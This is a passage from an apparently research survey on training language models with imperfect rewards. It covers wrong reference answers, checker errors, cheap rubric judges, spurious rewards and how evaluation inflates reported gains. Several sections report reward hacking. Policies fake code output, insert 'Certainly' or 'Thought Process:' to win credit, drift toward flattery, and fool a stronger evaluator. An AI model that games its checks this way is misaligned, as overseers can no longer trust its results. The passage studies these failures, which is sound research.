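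They then trained the same model on these problems with GRPO. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC than with correct references. The policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. A model trained with random integers as references did worse than the untrained model. When Zhu and Kang mixed correct and wrong references, the average drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

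The wrong references were easy to learn because they came from the model's own mistakes. The policy earned 149% more reward on them than on correct references, and its responses became shorter. The trained policy still did better than the untrained model with a single attempt per problem, but the untrained model scored up to 6.1 points higher with several attempts, so training had narrowed the range of problems the policy could solve.

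J gives the wrong prediction here. If every reference is wrong, right answers never earn a reward and some wrong ones do, so J is negative and accuracy should collapse. But the formula treats each problem separately, and a policy trained on wrong answers can still learn habits that help on other problems. This apparently happened when He, Zuo and colleagues trained on 32 wrong majority answers.

The disagreement also looks larger in Zhu and Kang's title than in the results. With half of the references wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by a little over 3 points, about as much as Lv and colleagues lost with 40% of the rewards reversed. But rewarding the box alone scored only about 8 points below training on correct references. The 3-point loss is therefore more than a third of what the correct answers contributed, so "destructive" is a reasonable description.

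#### Human errors in a real data set

Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made in BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each with a reference query in SQL. They checked 600 of its training questions and corrected 372. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions and tested them on a separate set that had also been corrected. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower in accuracy.

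Changing the training algorithm did not make up for wrong references, so a developer who suspects them has to fix the data. With half of the mathematical references wrong, five variants of GRPO all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct references. One of the five was forward correction, which fell short even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. It assumes that errors are unrelated to the question, which is not true of wrong references. On BIRD, forward correction was 5.1 to 16.3 points behind training on the corrected data.

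### Errors the policy can learn to produce

A wrong reference rewards only one wrong answer to one question, but a systematic false positive can reward the same trick on every question, as happened when policies learned to fool trained verifiers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared systematic errors with random ones on a task with a perfect checker, so they always knew the policy's true accuracy.

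The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. Each run lasted 500 steps, with a different kind of error added to the checker. They then tested the models on 500 new problems with the perfect checker.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
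| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers if the response uses a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English, so almost no right answer earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. (The policy can't avoid every false negative. If a checker rejects all answers in one subject, training on that subject achieves nothing.)

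Systematic false positives harmed training much more. When the checker accepted near misses, it was soon rewarding almost every response, so in most groups all the responses got the same score. The policy stopped improving but kept the arithmetic it had learned.

#### Why one word did so much more harm than another

Both policies did more than insert the rewarded word. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" began with a cheerful opening and then worked through the problem, mostly correctly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output, instead of doing the arithmetic.

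Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the rewarded phrase would have under a perfect checker. Suppose a group has two right answers, each with a GRPO advantage of +1, and two wrong ones, each with −1. If the phrase appears in one right response and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1) / 3, or about −0.33.

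They repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases, rewarding one in each run. The table shows four of the runs with OLMo.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

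When a rewarded phrase tends to accompany right answers, training makes it more common and progress stops early. The result for phrases that tend to accompany wrong answers depends on how common they are. "Reason step by" came from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, and training on right answers made it rarer still before the policy could exploit it. In rubric experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, policies similarly found a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already went with good responses.

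The checker's error rate before training does not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues restricted the checker that accepted near misses to answers on one side of the right one. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the policies did worse, especially OLMo. One-sided errors probably push the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently, because the right answer is no longer in the middle of the rewarded range.

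The harm also depends on how reliably a trick earns the false reward. When "python" earned it only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the word at all, and training was almost normal. A right answer always earns the reward, so on average it earns more than a trick that works half the time.

Occasional use of the perfect checker helped, but preventing collapse took more frequent use than preventing stagnation. Once every 10 steps was enough to keep the policies improving with "Certainly" and with near misses, but with "python" they needed it every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

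These results held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter model behaved the same way. But a smaller model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" in this task, so the error did not harm it.

### Cheap judges for rubrics

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) describes the largest test of naturally occurring errors, which used more than 11,000 H100 GPU-hours. The researchers screened 52 language models as rubric judges on medical conversations from HealthBench and chose 12 to use in training. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical prompts, and also trained the largest on legal and financial prompts. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, graded the trained Qwen3 models.

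Grading 1,000 HealthBench responses cost $133.20 with Claude and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google. Across all subjects, judging with Gemma cost 98.8% less than using the expensive graders, and the trained policy scored an average of 1.0 point below the best one. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy cut costs by 99.7% and left an average gap of 2.7 points.

The researchers measured those gaps from the best policy they trained. They never trained a policy with an expensive grader as the judge, so nobody knows how much better it would have been. They also picked Gemma after seeing the results. The averages hide a 6.2-point gap on the full medical test, where the cheapest suitable judge achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

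Some judges harmed training. The table shows scores on the hard HealthBench prompts. F1 measures how well a judge agrees with the expensive graders, combining precision and recall.

| Judge used in training | F1 | 8B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | Not applicable | 16% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 34% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 28% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 34% | 27% |
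| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 29% | 19% |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 21% | 3% |

When the smallest policy was trained with LFM2, the weakest judge, its responses shrank from about 800 tokens to about one. Only 3 of the 11 judges tried with that policy improved its performance on the full medical test. "Good enough" therefore describes a few well-chosen judges better than cheap judges in general.

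#### Why agreement doesn't settle the ranking

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the expensive graders equally often on these prompts. However, training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge doubled the larger policy's score, while training with Qwen3 8B halved it. The researchers don't know why Qwen3 8B failed, but several features of training explain why F1 can't rank judges reliably.

F1 counts every criterion equally, while the reward gives some criteria much more weight. F1 also counts errors that the group baseline makes harmless. If a judge wrongly credits the same criterion in all eight responses to a prompt, it makes eight mistakes, but every reward rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change. A second judge that makes only two mistakes, both in favor of responses that open with a compliment, has a better F1, but training with its rewards pushes the policy toward flattery.

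The researchers also measured agreement on a fixed set of responses by an untrained model. As the policy changes, it may write responses that the judge grades much less accurately.

Agreement still has some value. Without the Qwen3 8B judge, accuracy on individual criteria accounted for about 65% of the score differences associated with the choice of judge. For the 8B policy alone, with that judge included, the best measure accounted for about 10%. The researchers did not repeat runs with controlled random seeds, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

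### What the type of error explains, and what it doesn't

Gupta and Joshi argue that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, which explains most of the apparent contradictions. Lv and colleagues studied random errors, which a policy can't learn to cause, while Zhu and Kang studied wrong references, which pull the policy toward particular wrong answers. The "python" reward is the worst kind because it gave credit for a useless habit on every problem.

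The distinction also explains why the leaky MBPP tests that Zhang studied did little harm. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2, and that false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Each test suite probably misses different mistakes, so the policy could not learn one exploit that worked across problems. A language-model judge can have a single flaw that the policy can exploit on every problem. In another study in the survey, 94% of a policy's responses became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

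The type of error does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random reversals that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated. Researchers also disagree about which judge to prefer when none is accurate. *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* recommends high precision, while under Rad and colleagues' theory the judge with the highest J is preferable. These criteria can lead to different choices. A judge that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 60% of the right ones has perfect precision and a J of 0.4, while one with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 has a J of 0.7. Training should be faster with the second judge if its errors are random, but the first is safer if the policy can learn to cause false positives.

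A developer could often tell which case applies by measuring error rates on the policy's own responses throughout training. If the false-positive rate stays flat, the errors behave like noise, and J roughly indicates how much they harm training. If the rate rises, the policy is learning to produce responses that the reward wrongly accepts. In the arithmetic experiments with near misses, the rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues took similar measurements for rubrics, but Gupta and Joshi found that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of responses.

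Such measurements could show whether the cheap judges succeeded because their errors were harmless or because training stopped before the policies' responses triggered harmful ones. They might also explain why Qwen3 8B failed as a judge. They would take moderate effort, since checking 200 wrong responses at a checkpoint would estimate a false-positive rate of 10% to within about 4 points.

Where no perfect checker exists, a stronger judge usually has to decide which responses are wrong, but it can be fooled too. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with a reasoning model as its judge, which learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger model used to evaluate it. Flat error rates are therefore reassuring only if the judge measuring them does not share the training judge's weaknesses.

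## Whether the gains carry over to other subjects and other models

Gains from training can carry over in several ways. A model trained on chemistry questions might also improve in law, and a reward that works for Qwen models might also work for Llama models. Training might even enable a model to solve problems that it previously could not solve in hundreds of attempts. The evidence differs in each case, and some apparent transfer comes from how researchers read and score answers.

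### Learning mathematics from other subjects

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLPR, which rewards the model according to the mean probability it assigns to the tokens of the reference answer. They used about 77,000 questions, after removing the mathematics category, yet the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 63.0% to 78.0%. With a rule-based reward it reached 76.5%, so most of this transfer doesn't depend on using a likelihood reward.

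Many of the remaining questions, in subjects such as physics and finance, require calculation. With rule-based rewards, the model trained on them scored 54.9% on Minerva's quantitative problems, compared with 50.6% when trained only on mathematics. But the gain on MATH-500 doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned new mathematics, because the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B already scores 75.4%.

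Zhou and colleagues did a similar experiment with VeriFree, which rewards the probability of the whole reference answer. They removed all the mathematical examples from the training data, and the model still improved on both general and mathematical benchmarks.

The results from their main models show where training helped most, but they don't test transfer because those models were trained on the full mixture of subjects. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on parts of MMLU-Pro.

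| Subject | Before training | Trained verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 62.1% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.0% | 81.8% | 85.3% |
| History | 47.2% | 54.3% | 54.6% |
| Law | 31.4% | 35.4% | 37.3% |
| Health | 60.4% | 64.9% | 64.3% |

VeriFree gained 10 to 11 points in mathematics and physics but only about 6 in law and 4 in health, where success probably depends more on knowing facts. The trained verifier shows a similar pattern.

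Other studies also find limited transfer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) reports that Hu and colleagues found the benefits of reinforcement learning stay largely within the subjects trained on, while Huan and colleagues found that it transfers better than supervised fine-tuning. Tu and colleagues describe a study in which mathematics, code and science benefited broadly, while logic, simulation and questions about tables needed their own training. RLVE's 400 generated environments improved scores on benchmarks they didn't imitate, but only by a few points.

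### Other model families

Yu and colleagues also trained a Llama and a Gemma model on the same questions. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based reward | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | 52.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 35.6% | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 19.9% | 25.3% | 26.0% |

RLPR improved all three models and beat the rule-based reward on each, but by a large margin only on Llama. Almost a third of that margin comes from WebInstruct, whose test questions come from the same collection as the training questions. Yu and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the leads of 1.0 and 0.7 points on the other two models could be due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, for example, they tested a sample of 1,000 questions, and sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points.

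### A matched comparison of two rewards

*GeneralThinker* compares a 0/1 reward with one based on the log-probability of the reference answer, using the same Qwen2.5 model and the same 21,204 training questions. The questions come from MATH and a collection covering many subjects. Both rewards gave an average score of 31.5% on seven mathematical and scientific benchmarks. The log-probability reward did better on each of four general benchmarks, averaging 36.4% against 34.6%.

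This is good evidence that a likelihood reward can replace a checker on mixed data, but weaker evidence that it is better. Two of the four general benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Redux, are not independent, because MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU. The scores also depend on exact matching. GPQA normally has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, yet all the models scored below 21%. Many answers were probably marked wrong because of their format.

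*GeneralThinker* also proposes a way to give different tokens in a trace different amounts of credit. It shows the policy the reference answer and computes the probability of each token the policy wrote in its trace. It then compares this with the probability that a frozen copy gives the same token without seeing the answer. After normalization, the comparison gives each token t a weight ωₜ between −1 and 1, and the token's advantage becomes

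advantage of token t = A + λ · |A| · ωₜ

where A is the advantage of the whole response and λ is 0.1. Each token's credit therefore changes by at most 10%, and a token in a good response can't be penalized. An earlier version without these limits lowered the general average from 36.4% to 34.3%.

The limited version reached 37.0% on the general benchmarks and 34.0% in mathematics and science. More than half of the improvement in mathematics and science comes from AMC 2023, where the score rose from 20% to 30%. That benchmark has only 40 problems, so the model solved four more.

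### Better answers or better formatting

Zhou and colleagues also tested a released model from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with rule-based rewards. On MMLU-Pro, its accuracy rose from 25.1% to 30.5% in law but fell from 59.5% to 52.0% in mathematics. Training on mathematics seems unlikely to have made the model better at law and worse at mathematics, so something else probably affected the scores.

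Lyu used the same project's models to investigate one possible cause, the way evaluation software finds the final answer. In one example, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," and the trained model put "B" in a box. Both answers are right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marks the first one wrong. On the same responses to 500 science questions, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points from training, while one that accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere measured 9.8 points.

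Lyu repeated this comparison with four 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics, using three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with the usual programs and 4.0 with the more tolerant one, so about 82% of the apparent transfer was a change in format. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses instead.

Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which programs to use with which benchmarks, so the result doesn't mean that 82% of published gains are false. The effect was smaller when the program also looked for answers outside boxes. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different method, format explained only about 2% of the gain, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked.

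Comparing two trained models is more reliable than comparing a trained model with the original, because both trained models have practiced the required format. RLPR's advantage over the rule-based reward is therefore more trustworthy than its gain over the original model, which may not have reliably put its answers between the tags where Yu and colleagues looked for them.

### Gains from random rewards

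Another reason to distrust gains over the original model is that rewards unrelated to correctness can produce them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly uninformative rewards and measured the improvement on MATH-500.

| Response earns a reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| It matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
| It matches the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
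| It matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a box with something in it | 13.8 |

Coin-toss rewards achieved almost three-quarters of the gain from correct answers, although by the theory in the previous section they should only make the policy drift. On Llama and OLMo models, the same random rewards did little or even harmed performance. Majority voting and training on a single example, which other researchers had proposed based mainly on Qwen results, also often failed on these models.

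Researchers have proposed three main explanations: a side effect of the training algorithm, memorized test questions, and the strength of the original model.

#### A side effect of clipping

Most implementations of GRPO limit each update by clipping. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set amount, often 20%, training ignores further updates in the same direction. Shao and colleagues show in the revised version of their paper that clipping can favor tokens that were already likely.

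Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.05, and random rewards push it up and down equally often. If the probability rises more than 20%, to above 0.06, clipping blocks further increases but not decreases, so on average it moves back down. A token that starts at 0.9 never gets this downward push, because a 20% rise would take its probability above 1. But if its probability falls more than 20%, to below 0.72, clipping blocks further decreases, and on average it moves back up. Random rewards can therefore reinforce what the model already tends to do.

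One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to reason by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its responses before training and in more than 90% after training with random rewards. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Accuracy also rose when the researchers encouraged code in other ways, such as through the prompt.

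Using code more often can't explain the whole gain if those two accuracies stay the same. They imply a starting accuracy of 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0, or about 49%. Even if every response used code, accuracy would rise to only 60.9%, a gain of about 12 points instead of 21. The rest would have to come from more accurate responses, with or without code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also disputes the mechanism. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a training signal.

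#### Memorized test questions

The pretraining data for Qwen models may be contaminated, meaning that it includes problems from MATH-500. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests for this by giving a model only the beginning of each problem. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

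Tu and colleagues showed models 80% of each problem and asked for the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% of MATH-500 correctly and none of AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. AIME problems are also harder, so the contrast does not prove memorization, but a general ability to complete text seems unlikely to explain it. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama at completing the question.

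The gains from uninformative rewards also depend on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, rewarding correct answers did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorization in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo. Accuracy on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, improved slightly, and the gains were on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. These gains probably came from formatting. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that random rewards barely improved the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model, which had less to gain from learning to format its answers.

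#### A strong original model

The third explanation, also from *Exploration vs Exploitation*, is that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. When seven of a model's eight responses are right, a coin toss can mistakenly reward at most one, compared with an average of 3.5 when seven are wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same study found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

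Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found evidence that none of the three explanations is complete. They used two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one saved at the end of pretraining and the other soon afterward, during mid-training, which adds more selective and task-focused data. The test problems were newly generated arithmetic, so neither version could have memorized them.

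Each version produced a set of responses, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the responses. They then trained each version on each set 16 times.

| Responses written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Accuracy in best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
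| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The two versions responded differently to training even when the responses and rewards were identical, so the number of wrong responses rewarded by chance can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the later version had abilities it did not fully use, and that training could sometimes bring these out even when the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. Different versions of the model ranked in a similar order after supervised fine-tuning on text with the numbers masked, which involves no clipping.

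In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still asked for a worked solution to a math problem, but never exceeded 23% when the whole prompt was random. The instruction apparently brought out useful habits that training then reinforced.

The highest figures come from the best runs, and the average gains are much smaller. A developer could identify the best run only by testing the models against correct answers. Random rewards are therefore a poor way to train a model, even where they sometimes work.

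These explanations are compatible, and the large gain on MATH-500 probably has several causes. A Qwen model's improvement on an old mathematical benchmark is weak evidence that the reward was informative. RLPR's gain with Llama is more convincing than its larger gain with Qwen, because uninformative rewards usually fail on Llama.

### What the model could already do

Even correct rewards might only bring out existing abilities. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability s,

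pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of four problems. After training, it solves three of them 80% of the time and never solves the fourth. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 10% to 60%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) falls from 99.9% to 75%. Someone who measured only pass@1 would see the improvement and miss that the model can no longer solve the fourth problem.

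Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, according to Lyu. Models trained on rule-based rewards did better than their original versions with few attempts, but worse with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training of this kind does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. Studies of wrong reference answers and majority voting have also found that some abilities disappear while average accuracy holds steady or rises.

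Tu and colleagues describe contrary evidence. A model trained with ProRL, which runs for much longer than usual with periodic resets, reportedly produced solutions that did not appear in samples from the original model. The gains were largest where the original model had struggled. Another study found that GRPO tends to reinforce responses that are already likely. When the researchers rewarded unlikely responses more and trained for longer, the model proved more theorems when given many attempts.

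With many attempts, a model can also score well on pass@k by luck. On a four-option question, random guessing has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries, so a high score doesn't show that the original model could reason its way to the answer. Some researchers therefore count an attempt only if its reasoning is also valid, and by that measure training often helps more. A lucky guess rarely passes a proof checker, so the theorem-proving study is stronger evidence of new ability than a similar result on multiple-choice questions would be.

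Yu et al. and Zhou et al. mainly report average accuracy per attempt, so their results can't show whether likelihood rewards preserve rare solutions better than checkers do. Likelihood rewards might, because a trace can earn some credit even when the answer sampled after it would have been wrong, but this hasn't been tested.

### Scores that change with the evaluator

The same model can get different scores in different papers. Zhou and colleagues measured a gain of 3.4 points on MMLU-Pro for the SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-7B (47.8% to 51.2%). Yu and colleagues measured a gain of 8.8 points (45.3% to 54.1%), but they tested a sample of the questions, used another language model to help with scoring, and may have used different sampling settings. The difference between these two gains is larger than most of the differences between rewards that either paper reports.

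The way evaluation software finds answers can reverse a result. For the 500 science questions in Lyu's example, one widely used program measured a gain of 30.6 points, another measured a gain of 1.0, and a third measured a loss of 1.8. Across all of Lyu's comparisons, the highest and lowest measured gains differed by a median of 15 points.

Tu and colleagues retested several released models under standard conditions. One model scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, down from the reported 46.7%, while another scored 6.4 points higher than reported on a different benchmark. On AIME, which has 30 problems, chance and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

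Underestimating the original model's score also inflates the reported gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in a 2025 essay, compared the starting scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning with official scores and found that most were too low. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

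In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, Yu and colleagues found that one choice of training prompt lowered VeriFree's score by 8 points, while RLPR performed about equally well with all three prompts they tried.

The range of models is also narrow. Gupta and Joshi found that, of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Large models may behave differently, as Lyu's 32-billion-parameter example suggests.

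### What a convincing test would need

A convincing comparison of rewards would train models from at least two families, including one model well above 32 billion parameters, on the same questions with the same amount of computation. To test transfer, researchers would remove a whole subject from the training data, along with closely related questions from other subjects, and then test the models on that subject. Law might be a better subject to remove than mathematics, which is hard to separate from physics or finance.

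Each model would also need control runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. If a control run achieves most of the gain, the reward being tested has contributed little. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers is also a useful control. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to diagnose faults in the training of other models. On unfamiliar versions of the tasks, supervised fine-tuning raised the score from 34.0 to 85.5 out of 100, and 60 steps of reinforcement learning afterward added only 0.33 points. If they had compared only the final model with the original, reinforcement learning would have appeared to add nearly 52 points.

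Sagtani and Garg's result may not hold for longer training, larger models or subjects with fewer good examples, but they set a good standard for method. They fixed their main comparisons and the wording of their possible conclusions in advance, and tested on questions not used in training or tuning. The full study cost $8.69 in computing.

The test questions should be newer than every model in the comparison and numerous enough to detect small differences. At an accuracy of about 50%, 10,000 questions reduce the standard error of a score to half a percentage point. Several training runs per reward would show how much the results vary by chance, and pass@k curves for the original and trained models would show whether training had made the models lose any rare solutions. If researchers keep the responses, they can rescore them with a second evaluation program without more training.
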